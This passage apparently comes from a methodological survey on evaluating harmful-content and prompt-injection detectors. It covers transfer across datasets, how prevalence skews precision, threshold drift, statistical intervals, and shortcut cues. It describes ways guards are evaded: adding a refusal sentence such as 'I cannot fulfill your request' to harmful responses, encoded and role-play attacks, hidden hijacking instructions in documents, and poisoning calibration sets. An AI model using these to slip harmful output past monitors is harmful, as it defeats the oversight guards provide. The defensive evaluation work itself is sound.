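|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| AUROC | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| False-alarm rate | 47.3% | 32.6% |
| Harmful items missed | 16.7% | 26.1% |

Prototypes were more accurate than logistic regression on the new datasets. Their false alarm rate was about 15 points lower and their miss rate 9 points higher, while the AUROC was almost the same. This suggests that the two methods rank the items about equally well and that their thresholds, set on the original datasets, fell in different places on the new ones. Qiu and Li take the higher accuracy as a sign that prototypes are more robust, but raising the logistic regression's threshold would probably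 have produced a similar trade-off.

About 90% of the gain in accuracy comes from the three transfers from TomGibbs, a small dataset of attacks that use word-substitution ciphers. In those transfers, the logistic regression flagged between 72% and 91% of harmless items. Over the other nine transfers, the prototypes led by an average of only 0.2 points.

Two of the 12 transfers were easier than they should have been because WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts. Accuracy between these two datasets was above 90% in both directions. Over the other ten transfers, the logistic regression averaged 66.1% accuracy and the prototypes averaged 68.0%, while flagging every item would have scored about 57%. Qiu and Li disclose the overlap and report the difference between the methods without the two affected transfers.

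Some of the remaining loss may come from the labels. Three of the datasets label prompts, while BeaverTailsQA labels each answer given its question. Even a perfect detector of malicious prompts would wrongly flag every safe answer to a malicious prompt. Low accuracy on BeaverTailsQA therefore reflects both unfamiliar text and a different task.

With more datasets, an evaluator can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for classifiers of malicious prompts, using activation probes and 18 datasets. The usual method mixes all the datasets before splitting them into training and test sets. Fomin found that the usual method gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher, according to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026). If one of the mixed datasets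 is mostly attacks and another is mostly harmless, a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

### Evidence from agent security

Two evaluations from October 2026 found even larger failures in the related task of detecting attacks on agents, models that act through tools such as email or payment services. Their test designs also apply to detecting harmful content, although their results don't carry over directly.

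Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors that use the record of an agent's actions to determine whether an attacker has taken control of the agent. They trained five kinds of detector on a synthetic benchmark called AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from another, AgentDojo. The AUROCs were between 0.473 and 0.520, no better than chance.

A near-chance result on a second benchmark could mean that the detectors failed to transfer or that detectors of this kind cannot work on that benchmark, so any claim of failed transfer needs a control that trains and tests detectors on the second benchmark. The researchers ran this control by training the same kinds of detector on part of AgentDojo and testing them on other AgentDojo tasks. The AUROCs were between 0.741 and 0.996, so AgentDojo does contain signals that such detectors can learn.

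In the most striking case, a detector based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.999 within AgentDrift and 0.996 within AgentDojo, but only 0.520 when trained on one and tested on the other. It had learned wording that separated the two classes within each benchmark but not across them. The section on misleading cues discusses this problem.

A monitor that wasn't trained on either benchmark did far better, with an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. Its developer had already tested the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo, so the score may be a little high. The study also covers only one pair of benchmarks in one direction. Because the two differ in their tools, tasks and definitions of a successful attack, the results can't show which difference caused the trained detectors to do poorly.

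Including failed attacks also changed the results here. Abbasi and colleagues left 4,987 failed attacks out of the main test and scored them separately. When they added these runs as safe examples, the AUROCs of the transferred detectors rose from about 0.5 to between 0.572 and 0.645. The detectors were the same, but they happened to give failed attacks lower scores than ordinary harmless runs, so a paper that included the failed attacks could have reported some successful transfer.

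Liu asked whether the best detector on one benchmark is also the best on another. Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking the detectors. It is the share of detector pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Benchmarks compared | Kendall's tau for recall at a 1% false-alarm rate | Pairs in the same order (calculated, ignoring ties) |
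|---|---|---|
| BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 | About 50% |
| AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 | About 64% |
| BIPIA and τ-bench | 0.31 | About 65% |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The individual reversals are more convincing. PIGuard had the highest recall on BIPIA, at 95.1%, but caught only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo. Prismor caught 72.2% in AgentDojo but 15.2% in τ-bench. Given such differences, choosing a detector from a single leaderboard would be risky.

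False-alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67, which means that about five in six pairs kept their order. This may be because false alarms depend more on the format of the text, and the harmless outputs in both benchmarks are short structured records.

### A table by dataset and attack

A single average over datasets and attacks hides most of these problems. A table with one row for each combination is better, as in this invented example for a response-level detector.

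| Dataset and attack class | Attacks tried | Unsafe responses | Unsafe responses caught | Harmless items in the same format | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no disguise | 400 | 40 | 36 (90%) | 400 | 4 (1%) |
| A, role-play | 400 | 120 | 102 (85%) | 400 | 12 (3%) |
| A, encoding | 400 | 20 | 7 (35%) | 400 | 60 (15%) |
| B, no disguise | 300 | 30 | 24 (80%) | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| B, role-play | 300 | 90 | 63 (70%) | 300 | 15 (5%) |
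| B, encoding | 300 | 10 | 2 (20%) | 300 | 54 (18%) |

The detector catches 234 of the 310 unsafe responses, or 75%. Role-play produced two-thirds of those responses, so this figure mostly reflects how well the detector handles role-play. Giving each row equal weight lowers the average to 63%, and the worst row is 20%. All three figures are correct, so a paper should report all three, with the method used to calculate each.

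The worst row should include the number of responses it is based on. A detector with a true recall of 50% would catch two or fewer out of ten responses about 5% of the time, and in a table with many small rows, at least one is likely to show very low recall by chance. The next section explains how to compute intervals for these figures. Here, both datasets show low recall on encoded attacks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The guards in the *TRACE* benchmark also did much worse on encoded requests.

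The 93.9% for GuardrailAgent is an average of this kind that weights nine attack methods equally. The detection rate is 100% for four of the methods, but 78.1% and 75.6% for the two in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works. Chang and colleagues also report 87.5% on WildJailbreak, which isn't included in the average.

Even a good worst-case result covers only attacks that people wrote before they had tried the detector, so it cannot show that the detector will resist attackers who change their methods after seeing what gets through.

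Each attack class also needs harmless items in the same format. Without them, a detector can flag everything in that format without lowering its score, as in the test of ReasoningShield on disguised traces. In the invented table, the false-alarm rate is 1.4% on undisguised items but 16% on encoded ones.

Real detectors show differences of this size. Liu got matching harmless items by running the same tools with no attack in their output. One widely used detector flagged 3.8% of ordinary emails, web pages and software documentation, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. Qiu and Li tested the prototype detector on conversations, which it read one turn at a time along with the user's earlier messages. It flagged none of the 168 completely harmless conversations, but 45% of the 160 that used harmful vocabulary for a harmless purpose.

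Chang and colleagues report 16 false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts (1.6%). Of these prompts, 900 are plain instructions and 100 use role-play. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for each type, but both of the false alarms it prints are role-play prompts. If all 16 were, the false-alarm rate on harmless role-play would be 16%.

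## Setting thresholds, choosing metrics and measuring uncertainty

Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend directly on the share of unsafe items in a test set, but precision and F1 do. Precision and F1 can therefore differ widely between test sets even if the detector catches the same share of unsafe items and flags the same share of safe ones.

### How prevalence changes precision and F1

Suppose a share p of N outputs is unsafe, and a detector has recall r and a false-alarm rate f. It correctly flags rpN outputs and wrongly flags f(1 − p)N. N cancels, so

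precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If half of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, a detector with 85% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate raises 425 correct flags and 25 false ones, for a precision of 94.4%. If only 3.56% are unsafe, close to the rate Mishra and colleagues found across seven open models, the same detector raises about 30 correct flags and 48 false ones, and precision falls to 38.6%.

| Share unsafe | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
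|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.4% | 89.5% | 66.7% |
| 16.7% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 28.6% |
| 7.2% | 56.9% | 68.2% | 13.4% |
| 3.56% | 38.6% | 53.1% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 14.7% | 25.0% | 2.0% |

The 7.2% figure is the unsafe share of a pool of real-world Taiwanese data that *TWGuard* (2026) describes. The last column shows the baseline from earlier sections, 2p / (1 + p).

The share of unsafe responses varies enough between public benchmarks to distort comparisons of F1. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) evaluated a streaming guard on six sets of responses, in which the unsafe share ranged from 16.7% to 57.4%. An early version of the guard had an F1 of 72.3 on BeaverTails, where flagging every response would score 72.9. Its F1 on XSTest-Response was lower, at 68.0, but flagging every response there would score only 29.8.

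The final version missed 30.1% of unsafe responses on WildGuardTest and flagged 4.9% of safe ones, for an F1 of 71.9. If the share of unsafe responses had matched BeaverTails' and the error rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have been 80.6.

The formula for precision is easier to use as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (p / (1 − p)) × (r / f)

For half of all flags to be correct, the ratio of recall to false-alarm rate, r / f, must equal (1 − p) / p, where p is the prevalence. At 1% prevalence the required ratio is 99, so a detector with 85% recall would need a false-alarm rate below 0.86%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives the same ratio in a discussion of tools that predict violent crime. At 3.56% prevalence the required ratio falls to 27, and the same detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 3.1%.

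Prevalence can also change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, calculated that at 1% prevalence a single detector would have 56.5% precision and an ensemble only 12.8%, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. On the study's own test set, the ensemble had looked better.

A provider rarely knows the prevalence in its own traffic, but it can estimate it from the share of outputs the detector flags. If that share is q, then q = rp + f(1 − p), and so

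p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies to an automated judge of customer-service agents. If the detector in the table flags 8% of outputs, the estimated prevalence is 3.75%. When harm is rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. It becomes 4.9% if the true false-alarm rate is 4%, and 2.5% if it is 6%. A detector that flags nothing gives no useful estimate, as happened with the judge on one dataset. Having people label a random sample of outputs is safer.

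### Which measure suits which decision

| Measure | Thresholds covered | Depends on prevalence | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | All | No | Whether a signal is worth developing |
| AUPRC | All | Yes | Which ranking to give reviewers who start with the highest scores |
| F1 | One | Yes | Which verdicts to prefer when a miss and a false alarm are equally costly |
| Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | One | No | Which detector to deploy within a false-alarm budget |

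AUPRC is useful to a review team only if the test set has about the same prevalence as the team's queue. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A miss and a false alarm therefore lower F1 equally, but few providers would choose to weight them equally. Papers also need to state which version of F1 they use. On one test set in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the same guard scores 0.852 when F1 is computed for the unsafe class alone and 0.866 when it is averaged over both classes.

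AUROC can be high even when recall is close to zero at the threshold a provider would use. For example, if every attack scores above 92% of safe prompts but below the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of safe prompts catches no attacks.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored examples. Against one family of attacks on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe prompts. On Llama-2, recall against the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly reports that several detectors scored well on AUROC and AUPRC but did poorly under strict false-alarm limits.

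*Reasoning's Razor* found that AUROC can also rank two detectors in the wrong order for a low false-alarm budget. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives an example. Gao trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse a request, then retrained it to concentrate on false-alarm rates below 10%. Retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% budget it raised recall from 77.8% to 81.1% and reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.7% to 6.7%.

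Gao labels this result exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt for a 5% budget lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. The example shows that AUROC can mislead, but we can't tell from it how often this happens.

Gao also tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks individual attempts, while the false-alarm limit applies to whole cases with up to ten attempts each. This stricter way of counting alarms explains part of the contrast.

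### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

A detector can raise its recall just by flagging more, so a fair comparison has to hold false alarms constant.

1. Choose a false-alarm budget that the provider could afford. Suppose reviewers can check 500 flags a day from 100,000 outputs, of which 1% are unsafe. A detector with 40% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise 400 correct flags and 99 false ones, which just fits.
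2. Run every detector on the same safe validation items and set each threshold to meet the budget. With 1,000 items and a 1% budget, the threshold is the 11th-highest score, and the detector flags only items that score above it.
3. Freeze the thresholds.
4. Run the detectors on the test set. Report each one's recall and the false-alarm rate it actually reached.

Tied scores can make the budget hard to meet exactly, especially for guards that give many items a probability close to 1. Flagging only the items strictly above the threshold keeps the validation rate within the budget but loses some recall.

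The last step matters because a threshold based on 1,000 safe items is only approximate. Even if the test items come from the same source, the true false-alarm rate could easily be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. If one detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.6% on the test set and another has 1.7%, the second may have higher recall only because its threshold is looser.

Developers don't set their guards' native verdicts to the same false-alarm rate. Some choose a cautious default and others a permissive one, so comparing verdicts partly compares these choices. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* avoids this by comparing guards at matched false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. The original guard needed a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10% to match the recall that its fine-tuned versions reached at 1%. Fine-tuning had therefore improved how the guard ranked items, which lowering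 the threshold alone would not have done.

When one method has only one operating point, the evaluator can adjust the other method's threshold to match it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) did this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* when they compared activation monitors with the model's own refusals.

Tuning thresholds on the test set gives an advantage that a deployed detector won't have. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised their guard's average F1 by about 3 points. They instead used one rule for all six benchmarks, but still chose it on those benchmarks. When they chose the rule on half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half, average F1 fell from 83.6 to 83.3. The drop is small, but it erases the guard's lead over the best Qwen3Guard models, which was only 0.06 points.

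The split probably doesn't remove all of the advantage, because the developers had also used the guard's errors on these six benchmarks to design new training data before splitting the benchmarks.

### How thresholds drift

After a provider sets a threshold, changes in the attacks can affect recall but not the false-alarm rate. Changes in the harmless traffic affect the false-alarm rate. If the detector is a probe, a new version of the source model can affect both, because it changes the activations the probe reads.

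In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released prompt-injection detectors and a general language model used as a judge. Biswas set the threshold for each at the score that 1% of 399 harmless prompts exceeded, then applied those thresholds to jailbreak prompts and to documents with hidden instructions that hijack the model's task, for example by making it reply in another language.

| Detector | Direct attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Hidden instructions missed | Harmless documents flagged | AUROC on documents |
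|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 53.2% | 1.0% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 83.7% | 8.3% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31.2% | 8.1% | 80.5% | 0.1% | 0.909 |

With the threshold fixed, the released detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the type. The detectors and the judge failed on hidden instructions for different reasons. The judge ranked most of these attacks above the harmless documents, but its threshold was too strict for this data and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks while keeping false alarms within the original 1% limit. ProtectAI-v2 ranked the attacks slightly worse than chance, so a new threshold wouldn't help.

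Each threshold also depends on only about four harmless prompts (1% of 399), so the thresholds are imprecise. Because the test moved from short prompts to documents, the harmless text changed along with the attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the harmless prompts. They used 200 curated instructions to set thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, then applied those thresholds to prompts from real users. MTK's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2% on four source models. With only 200 prompts for setting thresholds, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but most results for the five detectors they tested were higher.

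Setting MTK's threshold on real users' prompts brought its false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but lowered recall. With the earlier threshold, average recall on Llama-2 over twelve attack families was 96.5%, but the detector also flagged almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. With the new threshold, average recall fell to 57.0%.

A model update can make an existing threshold unsuitable without changing how items are ranked. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUROC is unchanged, but more safe items exceed the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this effect in 18 comparisons of models before and after public updates. In the worst case, a probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison, so a provider monitoring only AUROC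 would have missed the increase in false alarms.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it at least doubled only twice and fell by at least half once. The two groups used different kinds of update and different input formats, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

After each update, a provider can rescore its stored safe validation prompts and choose a new threshold. In the first nine comparisons, this restored the false-alarm rate to its target without new labels.

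The stored prompts then need protection. If an attacker adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, those ten use up the whole 1% allowance, and the new threshold rises above almost all other scores. In Shire and Kim's test, the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### How many safe items a low false-alarm rate needs

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 200 safe items. If its true false-alarm rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)^200. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper limit for f of 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. The detector might therefore never flag a safe output, or it might flag 15 of every 1,000. If it has 85% recall and 3.56% of outputs are unsafe, its precision could be anywhere from 68% to 100%.

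The same calculation gives the smallest number of safe items that can support a claim with 95% confidence, assuming no false alarms at all.

| Claimed limit on the false-alarm rate | Safe items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One or two false alarms raise these numbers quickly. Three false alarms on 3,000 items give a measured rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.26%. XSTest-Response has about 368 safe responses, so even a detector that raises no false alarms on it can't support a claim of a false-alarm rate much below 0.8%.

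Gao applies the rule before choosing a threshold. One of the four tests had only 23 independent safe units for calibration, too few even for a 10% false-alarm limit, so the procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting that as a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading. Having enough calibration data doesn't prevent drift, either. In the agent test, which had 100 safe cases for calibration, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data.

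### Intervals for recall

The Wilson interval works well for recall and other shares, even with small samples. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* uses it for a set with fewer than 1,000 examples per result. If a detector catches a share s of n unsafe items, the 95% interval is

[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In the previous section's invented table, the detector caught 2 of 10 encoded attacks, which gives an interval of 6% to 51%. It caught 102 of 120 role-play attacks, which gives an interval of 78% to 90%.

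This formula assumes independent items, but several outputs often come from the same prompt. If a detector catches one of them, it will probably catch the others. With k outputs per prompt and a correlation ρ between outputs from the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For 100 prompts with five outputs each and a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 3.4, so the 500 outputs carry about as much information as 147 independent ones.

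A clustered bootstrap accounts for this. The software draws 100 prompts at random with replacement from the original 100, including all five of a prompt's outputs each time it draws that prompt. It then computes recall, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To include the uncertainty in the threshold, it can also resample the validation prompts and set a new threshold each time. The method fails for a detector with no false alarms, because every resample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero width.

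To compare two detectors, the software should use the same resampled prompts for both and record the difference in recall. Gao used this method in a test on high-stakes inputs, resampling whole medical specialties, to compare a monitor that used activations and text with one that used only text. At a 10% budget, the combined monitor's recall was 7.6 points higher, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 22.1 points, which is compatible with a large benefit or none.

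### Testing a gap between two detectors

McNemar's test, described earlier, is suited to comparing two detectors on the same independent items. Suppose two detectors with matched false-alarm rates classify 500 harmful items as follows.

| | Detector B catches | Detector B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A catches | 370 | 30 |
| Detector A misses | 18 | 82 |

Detector A catches 400 items (80.0%) and detector B catches 388 (77.6%), a gap of 2.4 points. If they were equally good, we'd expect the 48 disagreements to split about evenly. The test statistic is

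(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.08. An exact calculation, which is safer with so few disagreements, gives 0.11. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly −0.3 to 5.1 points, so A may well be better, but this test doesn't establish it.

An unpaired test, which treats the two results as coming from separate sets of 500 items, would give a p-value of about 0.35. A paired test is more sensitive because it removes variation in item difficulty that affects both detectors.

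If the true gap is 2.4 points and the detectors keep disagreeing this often, an evaluator would need about 1,300 harmful outputs for an 80% chance of a significant result. At 3.56% prevalence, finding that many means labelling more than 36,000 outputs. For this reason, test sets usually have a much higher share of harmful outputs than real traffic. This is fine as long as the evaluator recalculates precision for the real prevalence.

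If several outputs share a prompt, the paired bootstrap should replace McNemar's test. Testing 20 attack types separately should produce about one result with p below 0.05 even if the detectors are equally good.

These methods all resample the test items for a detector that is already trained, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Measuring that variation requires training the detector several times with different random seeds.

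Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with about 50 seeds for each source model. The seed determines which examples the detector stores and which attacks it is tested on. On Mistral, recall against one attack family ranged from 0% to 100% across seeds, although the average AUROC over all families was fairly stable. Changing only the stored examples produced the same range.

MTK's public release includes one seed for each of four source models. Out of 50 seeds ranked by average AUROC, the released seed came first on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why. Four seeds picked at random would all rank in the top two about once in 400,000 tries, so the released results probably overstate what others would get by rebuilding the detector.

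## Checking which cues a detector relies on

A detector can have high recall and few false alarms on a test set without recognising harm. If nearly every safe response in the data is a refusal, a detector that recognises refusals will do well until it gets a harmful response that also contains a refusal. Refusal wording is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but doesn't make the text safe or harmful.

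An evaluator can test whether a detector relies on a cue rather than the harm itself by changing the cue and keeping the harm, which should leave the verdict the same. The evaluator can also remove the harm and keep the cue, which should change the verdict. When an edit adds or deletes text, the evaluator also needs an irrelevant edit of about the same size as a control, because some detectors change their verdicts after almost any edit.

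| Cue | Why it can predict the label | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal wording | Most safe responses to harmful prompts are refusals | Insert a refusal into a harmful response | Published for responses |
| Dataset phrasing | Each dataset has its own sentence patterns | Replace the harmful content but keep the sentence | Published for prompts |
| Prompt topic | Harmful items cluster around dangerous subjects | Compare harmful and harmless items on the same topic | Published for prompts |
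| Blunt wording | Many test prompts state the harm outright | Reword the request without changing its aim | Published for prompts |
| Length | Refusals tend to be shorter than harmful answers | Compare items of similar length, and score a classifier that knows only the length | Partly published |
| Formatting | Instructions often come as numbered lists | Turn lists into paragraphs and paragraphs into lists | Proposal |
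| Source-model style | Different models may supply the safe and unsafe items | Compare only outputs from the same model | Proposal |

### Refusals inside harmful responses

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited the training data of two guards. WildGuard's training set, WildGuardMix, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". GuardReasoner's training set, GR-Train, has 19,750 refusals to harmful prompts, only 114 of them labeled "harmful".

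A classifier that labelled every refusal safe and everything else harmful would be right on 89% of these examples in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. Training on this data therefore barely penalises a guard for ignoring what follows a refusal.

To test whether guards had learned this shortcut, the researchers inserted a one-sentence refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request," into responses labelled harmful and left the rest unchanged. They counted a failure when a guard flagged the original response but passed it with at least one of three refusal sentences added. As controls, they used three sentences that refuse nothing, including a statement that Paris is the capital of France.

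The table gives results for 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, with the new sentence at the start. The failure rate is a share of all harmful responses, so it can't exceed the guard's original recall.

| Guard | Original recall | Failures with a refusal | Failures with a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
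| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8 billion | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4 billion | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

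WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful responses it had previously caught. Adding a single sentence that apologises and then declines caused a failure rate of 37.72%. The effect grew as the refusal became more complete: "fulfill your request" caused no failures, "I cannot" caused failures on 4.63% of responses, and "I cannot fulfill your request" on 21.35%. This is good evidence that WildGuard responds to the meaning of a refusal and not just to extra text.

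For the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, a refusal at the start of a response raised the failure rate by only about 2 percentage points more than an irrelevant control sentence did. The small Llama Guard failed 39.09% of the time when the refusal came at the end of responses from another test set, Aegis2. But the experiments used control sentences only at the start, so we can't tell how much of that figure is due to general instability.

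The last two guards in the table were trained on Aegis2 data, and refusals affected them barely more than the controls did. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe responses that offer alternatives, explain the harm or redirect the conversation, so a smaller share of its safe examples are plain refusals. This may explain the weaker effect, but these guards also differ from the others in their base models and training. A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on WildGuardMix, one with the data unchanged and one with some harmful responses that contain refusals.

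Five of the nine guards also label whether a response is a refusal. For the larger Qwen3Guard, only 18.6% of the changes from harmful to safe came with a change in the refusal label, so that label is a poor warning sign of such changes. It could also add errors under GLiGuard's rule that a predicted refusal overrides an unsafe verdict. At least one of the three sentences changed WildGuard's refusal label on 51.52% of harmful responses, and a guard with the same weakness and GLiGuard's rule would pass all of those responses.

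Responses like these also occur without anyone inserting text. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a case where the model refused a request and gave operational guidance in the same answer. It warns that automated graders may count such answers as safe.

### What the repair changed

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. They searched each guard for attention heads and neurons that contribute to the failures, using up to 300 cases in which a refusal had changed the verdict and 150 ordinary examples whose verdicts should stay the same. They then set the outputs of those heads and neurons to zero, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of those they considered.

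After the repair, the mean failure rate across seven guards for refusals at the start of the response fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The average excludes the two guards trained on Aegis2 because they had few failures to repair. Although the repair used only refusals at the start of responses, the failure rate for refusals at the end also fell, from 12.17% to 2.82%. Mean F1 fell slightly, from 75.26% to 74.96%.

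Some of the improvement probably comes from the repaired guards flagging more responses of every kind. The published F1 and recall imply that the false-alarm rate rose from 5.6% to 11.9% for the small Llama Guard and from 2.6% to 6.4% for the larger one. A guard that flags more readily will also flag more harmful responses that contain a refusal. The result for the larger Qwen3Guard is more convincing, because its failures fell from 6.03% to zero while its false-alarm rate stayed near 5%. Comparing every guard before and after the repair at the same false-alarm rate would show how much of the improvement comes from flagging more responses.

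### Sentence patterns and topics in prompts

The studies in this part and the next tested detectors of harmful prompts, not harmful outputs. Their methods would also work on responses and traces, but the results may not carry over.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. They then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for the new prompts is benign.

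The probes classified at least 98.6% of the original prompts correctly but only 8% to 37% of the cleaned ones, flagging the rest even though they were harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased cleaned prompts to change their sentence patterns, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of requests in malicious datasets.

This doesn't show that every probe has the same fault, because all the harmless training prompts came from one of two general instruction datasets, which a probe could learn to recognise. The cleaned prompts may also be odd, since GPT-4o had to choose harmless words that sounded like the originals.

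In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on 450 pairs of requests that share a topic. One request in each pair is harmful and the other is legitimate. For example, one might be for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. The probes were trained on 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions, and each used a threshold meant to catch 95% of harmful requests.

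| Five probes | Broad test data | 70 main pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

The harmless requests in the broad test came from XSTest, whose prompts look dangerous but are safe. A detector with a low false-alarm rate on XSTest could therefore still flag legitimate requests about malware or similar subjects. Wang and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest with their own probes, so results on this benchmark also depend heavily on a probe's training and threshold.

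Within a pair, the probes gave the harmful request the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. Their scores reflected some information about harm, but scores from different pairs overlapped so much that no single threshold worked well. Classifiers trained on the matched pairs did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs for the three models tested. Much of the original probes' poor performance therefore came from their training data.

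Matched pairs can also contain shortcuts. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.955 on the main pairs after training on other pairs from the same set. An automated judge rated 93% of all the pairs as sharing a topic but only 72% as similarly phrased. Anyone who builds such pairs should check how well simple text features separate them, as the next section describes.

The equivalent test for response-level detectors is to keep the request and change the answer. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) follows a similar principle, labeling its data by what the reply does and never by how alarming the request sounds. But one group of examples contrasts a one-line refusal with a full harmful procedure, so a probe could still rely on refusal wording or length. A better test pair would be two full answers to the same question about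 malware, one explaining how to remove it and the other how to spread it.

Harmless questions about games and fiction can also help show whether a detector relies on keywords. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that most probes it tested flagged harmless questions about Plague Inc., a game in which players spread a disease. The paper also measures how many tokens in a text activate a probe, because a probe that depends on keywords tends to respond to only a few.

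### Blunt requests and polite ones

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of each of 647 harmful requests, all with the same aim. The source model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones. Two graders judged the answers against the original requests, and both found a harmful answer for 86% of the requests that the model refused in the blunt version but answered in a softer one.

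The guards were also much worse at catching the indirect versions. Each used a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

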